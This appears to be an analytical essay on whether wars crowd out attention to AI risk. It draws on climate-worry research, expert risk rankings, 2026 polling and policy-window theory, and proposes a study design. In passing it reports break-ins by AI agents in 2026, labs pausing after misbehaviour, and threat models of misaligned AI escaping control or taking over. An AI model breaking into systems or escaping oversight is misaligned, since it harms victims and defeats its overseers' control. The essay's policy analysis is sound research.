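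COVID-19 allowed a better test, because researchers could question the same people before and during the crisis. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Respondents' ratings of how serious climate change was didn't change significantly on three of four measures, and fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale on the fourth. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19.

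Attention to climate change fell much more than worry did. Among about 124 million British tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell 56%, from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% during it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that in several countries, attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. Their earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, reports the same pattern for terrorism. Attention may therefore be more limited than worry, a finding that Weber, the theory's best-known advocate, contributed to as a co-author.

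Even though war frightens people more than other crises do, the Ukrainians whose lives it changed most were more likely to worry about climate change. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. About 56% of those who said the war had changed their lives completely worried a lot about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of the least affected. After adjusting for age, sex and region, the most affected had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low concern.

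This result is weaker than it looks. The survey has no pre-war figures, so the people hit hardest by the war may already have been more worried before it. People who choose the top of one scale may also tend to choose the top of others. And the question asked about weather over the next three years, so it measured concern about a near-term danger, not a distant one.

Distance from the fighting may also matter. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies among Europeans whom neither crisis had directly affected. They also cite an experiment in which the war did not make Germans less willing to support climate action. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that climate worry falls during armed conflicts.

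Climate change may also be harder to displace from public attention than AI risk. Evensen and colleagues suggest that over the previous decade it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Most people have had only a few years to form a view of AI, and newer opinions tend to be less stable. On the other hand, AI is still regularly in the news.

### Where experts rank AI

Each year the World Economic Forum asks experts to assess 33 global risks, and more than 900 took part for the 2025 edition. The rankings below come from the 2025 report, the Forum's *3 surprising findings in this year's Global Risks Report* (2025) and its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

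| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from AI, next two years | 31st | 30th |
| Harm from AI, next ten years | 6th | 5th |
| War involving states, current year | 1st, chosen by 23% | 2nd, chosen by 14% |

AI's two-year rank fell two places in 2025, when war topped the list, and rose one place when fewer experts chose war. This is consistent with war drawing attention away from AI, but the changes are tiny. Rankings also exaggerate such shifts, because when one risk rises another must fall, even if people are just as worried about it as before.

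AI rose further than any other risk between the World Economic Forum's two-year and ten-year lists. The experts still considered AI a risk, but they expected its harm later. The Forum suggests that they saw it as distant or as part of more current risks such as war and disinformation. A government that plans two years ahead would therefore give AI a low priority even in peacetime.

### American opinion during the Iran war

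By late March 2026, a month into the war, 29% of American voters named Iran, foreign policy or war as the most important issue, more than named the economy, according to Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026). By 27 April the economy was the top issue again, although the war was still going on.

The closest category to AI in Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem is advances in computers and technology.

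| 2026 | War in the Middle East | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| March | 5% | under 0.5% |
| April | 8% | 1% |
| May | 5% | under 0.5% |
| June | 4% | under 0.5% |
| July | 3% | under 0.5% |
| August | 5% | 1% |
| September | 7% | 1% |

The share of people naming technology as the nation's top problem was no lower in months when more people named the war. But so few people named technology to begin with that these figures can't rule out the war drawing attention away from it. Immigration had more room to fall. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that 20% named it in February, before the war. That share fell to 14% in March and 8% in May, though news about immigration itself may have caused some of the drop.

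Polls that ask directly about AI find widespread concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. In Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Concern also grew during the years of war in Ukraine and the Middle East. In Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), the share of people who chose a statement about AI's risks over one about its potential rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, though it might have risen faster without the wars.

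The total amount of public worry doesn't seem to have been fixed in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that the share of people very concerned about petrol and energy prices rose from 43% in January to 74% in early October. The shares very concerned about food prices, housing, jobs and the stock market also rose, by one to seven percentage points. The war may have caused several of these increases, since higher fuel prices raise food prices. Half the respondents were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but Pew gives no earlier figure.

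Still, people who worry about AI can vote on other issues. In October 47% of registered voters called the Iran war extremely important to their vote (UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*), and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that living costs ranked well ahead of AI. War seems to affect how people rank AI among their concerns more than how much they worry about it. Rivalry between states affects what they want done about it. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans feared that AI would act on its own to harm people and wanted slower development, yet most also thought their country had to develop it faster than China.

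### Press and government time

Nobody seems to have measured press coverage of AI risk during the wars of 2022 to 2026, so the evidence on coverage is mostly the timing of events. ChatGPT came out nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine and set off a worldwide debate about AI. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, flew to Israel twelve days after Hamas attacked it in October 2023, gave a speech on AI's dangers a week later, and hosted the Bletchley summit the week after that.

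The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 also happened during a war. In September, four Republican senators joined Democrats in voting to limit American involvement in Iran. That same month, the White House agreed to an AI incident channel with China and signed an accord with six companies, so the war didn't stop the president from dealing with AI. A government busy with a war might well settle for agreements this loose, but Trump's dislike of regulation explains their looseness at least as well. When he postponed his AI safety order in May, he cited China, not the war.

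### How crises open agendas

Crises can also help a neglected cause. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that the American government takes up a long-ignored issue when officials recognise a problem, have a workable proposal and find the political mood favourable. These conditions usually develop separately. When they come together, often because of a crisis, they open a "policy window" that can close within months. Advocates who already have a proposal written can push it through before attention moves on.

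A war creates political support mainly for measures that address the war's own problems. If enemy hackers shut down a power grid, legislators will pay for cyber defence, some of which would also obstruct an escaped AI. If a missile hits a data centre, as happened in the Gulf, they will want air defences, which do nothing about misaligned goals. Support for testing military AI would grow most if an autonomous weapon killed its own side's soldiers.

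Kingdon's account implies that the break-ins should have opened a policy window for AI safety. The problem was plain, and proposals for incident reports and outside evaluators already existed. But a favorable political mood was missing because the president opposed binding rules. Fewer wars and crises might not have changed that, although the midterm elections in November might.

### A test nobody has run

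No published study appears to have tested crowding out for AI directly, but researchers could copy the design that Sisco and colleagues used for COVID-19. The dates on which wars begin have little to do with AI news, so the outbreaks of February 2022, October 2023 and February 2026 could each serve as a natural experiment. The researchers would compare the weeks before and after on separate measures:

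- Worry, by asking the same people about AI each time.
- Coverage, by counting articles about AI escaping control as a share of all news.
- Government time, from hearings, the progress of bills and the lists of meetings that British ministers publish.

Measuring a war's effect on AI coverage requires a comparison country, because AI coverage also changes for other reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI articles fall from 0.40% to 0.30% of the news in a country at war, and from 0.40% to 0.36% in a country whose press hardly covers the war. The war would then account for 0.06 percentage points of the first country's drop, and a general decline in AI news for the other 0.04. February 2026 would be a difficult case, because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head in the same days as the attack on Iran and would have raised AI coverage.

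Wars and crises probably have only a small effect on concern about AI risk, so it helps to survey the same people before and after. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in concern from 50% to 47% would require about 4,400 respondents per round if each round surveyed new people, but only about 1,300 if the same people answered twice and their two answers correlated at 0.7. Ordinary polls of a thousand people would usually miss such a change.

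### What attention buys

A war that draws attention away from AI risk makes takeover more likely only if that attention would have changed a decision about safety. In 2026 public concern was high, and the US federal government still passed no binding limits on frontier AI. Losing some of that concern to a war would have made little difference, at least in the short run. The AI labs' pauses that summer followed misbehaviour that the labs or the victims had discovered, and didn't depend on headlines about AI risk.

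Suppose, for illustration, that Congress has a 15% chance in a given year of passing a testing law that would cut a misaligned system's chance of gaining access by a fifth. If a war halves attention to AI for three months and the law's chance of passing falls in proportion, to about 13%, the system's expected chance of gaining access rises by about 0.4% in relative terms. If the war halves attention all year, the rise is about 1.5%. Both increases are far smaller than the one hasty military deployment could cause. The effect would be larger if the war broke out just after an alarming accident, when most of the year's chance of passing a law might fall within a few weeks.

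Attention to AI doesn't always lead to more caution. Publicity about what AI can do attracts investors and alarms rival governments, and when AI gets less attention, officials may be able to agree on technical standards without a political fight.

Specialists' attention is harder to replace than the public's. A few hundred people at the safety institutes and laboratories know how to examine a frontier model for hidden goals. If a war moved half of them to cyber defence or weapons work, testing would immediately shrink or stop, regardless of public concern about AI. The Iran war isn't publicly known to have done this, but a war between the United States and China probably would.
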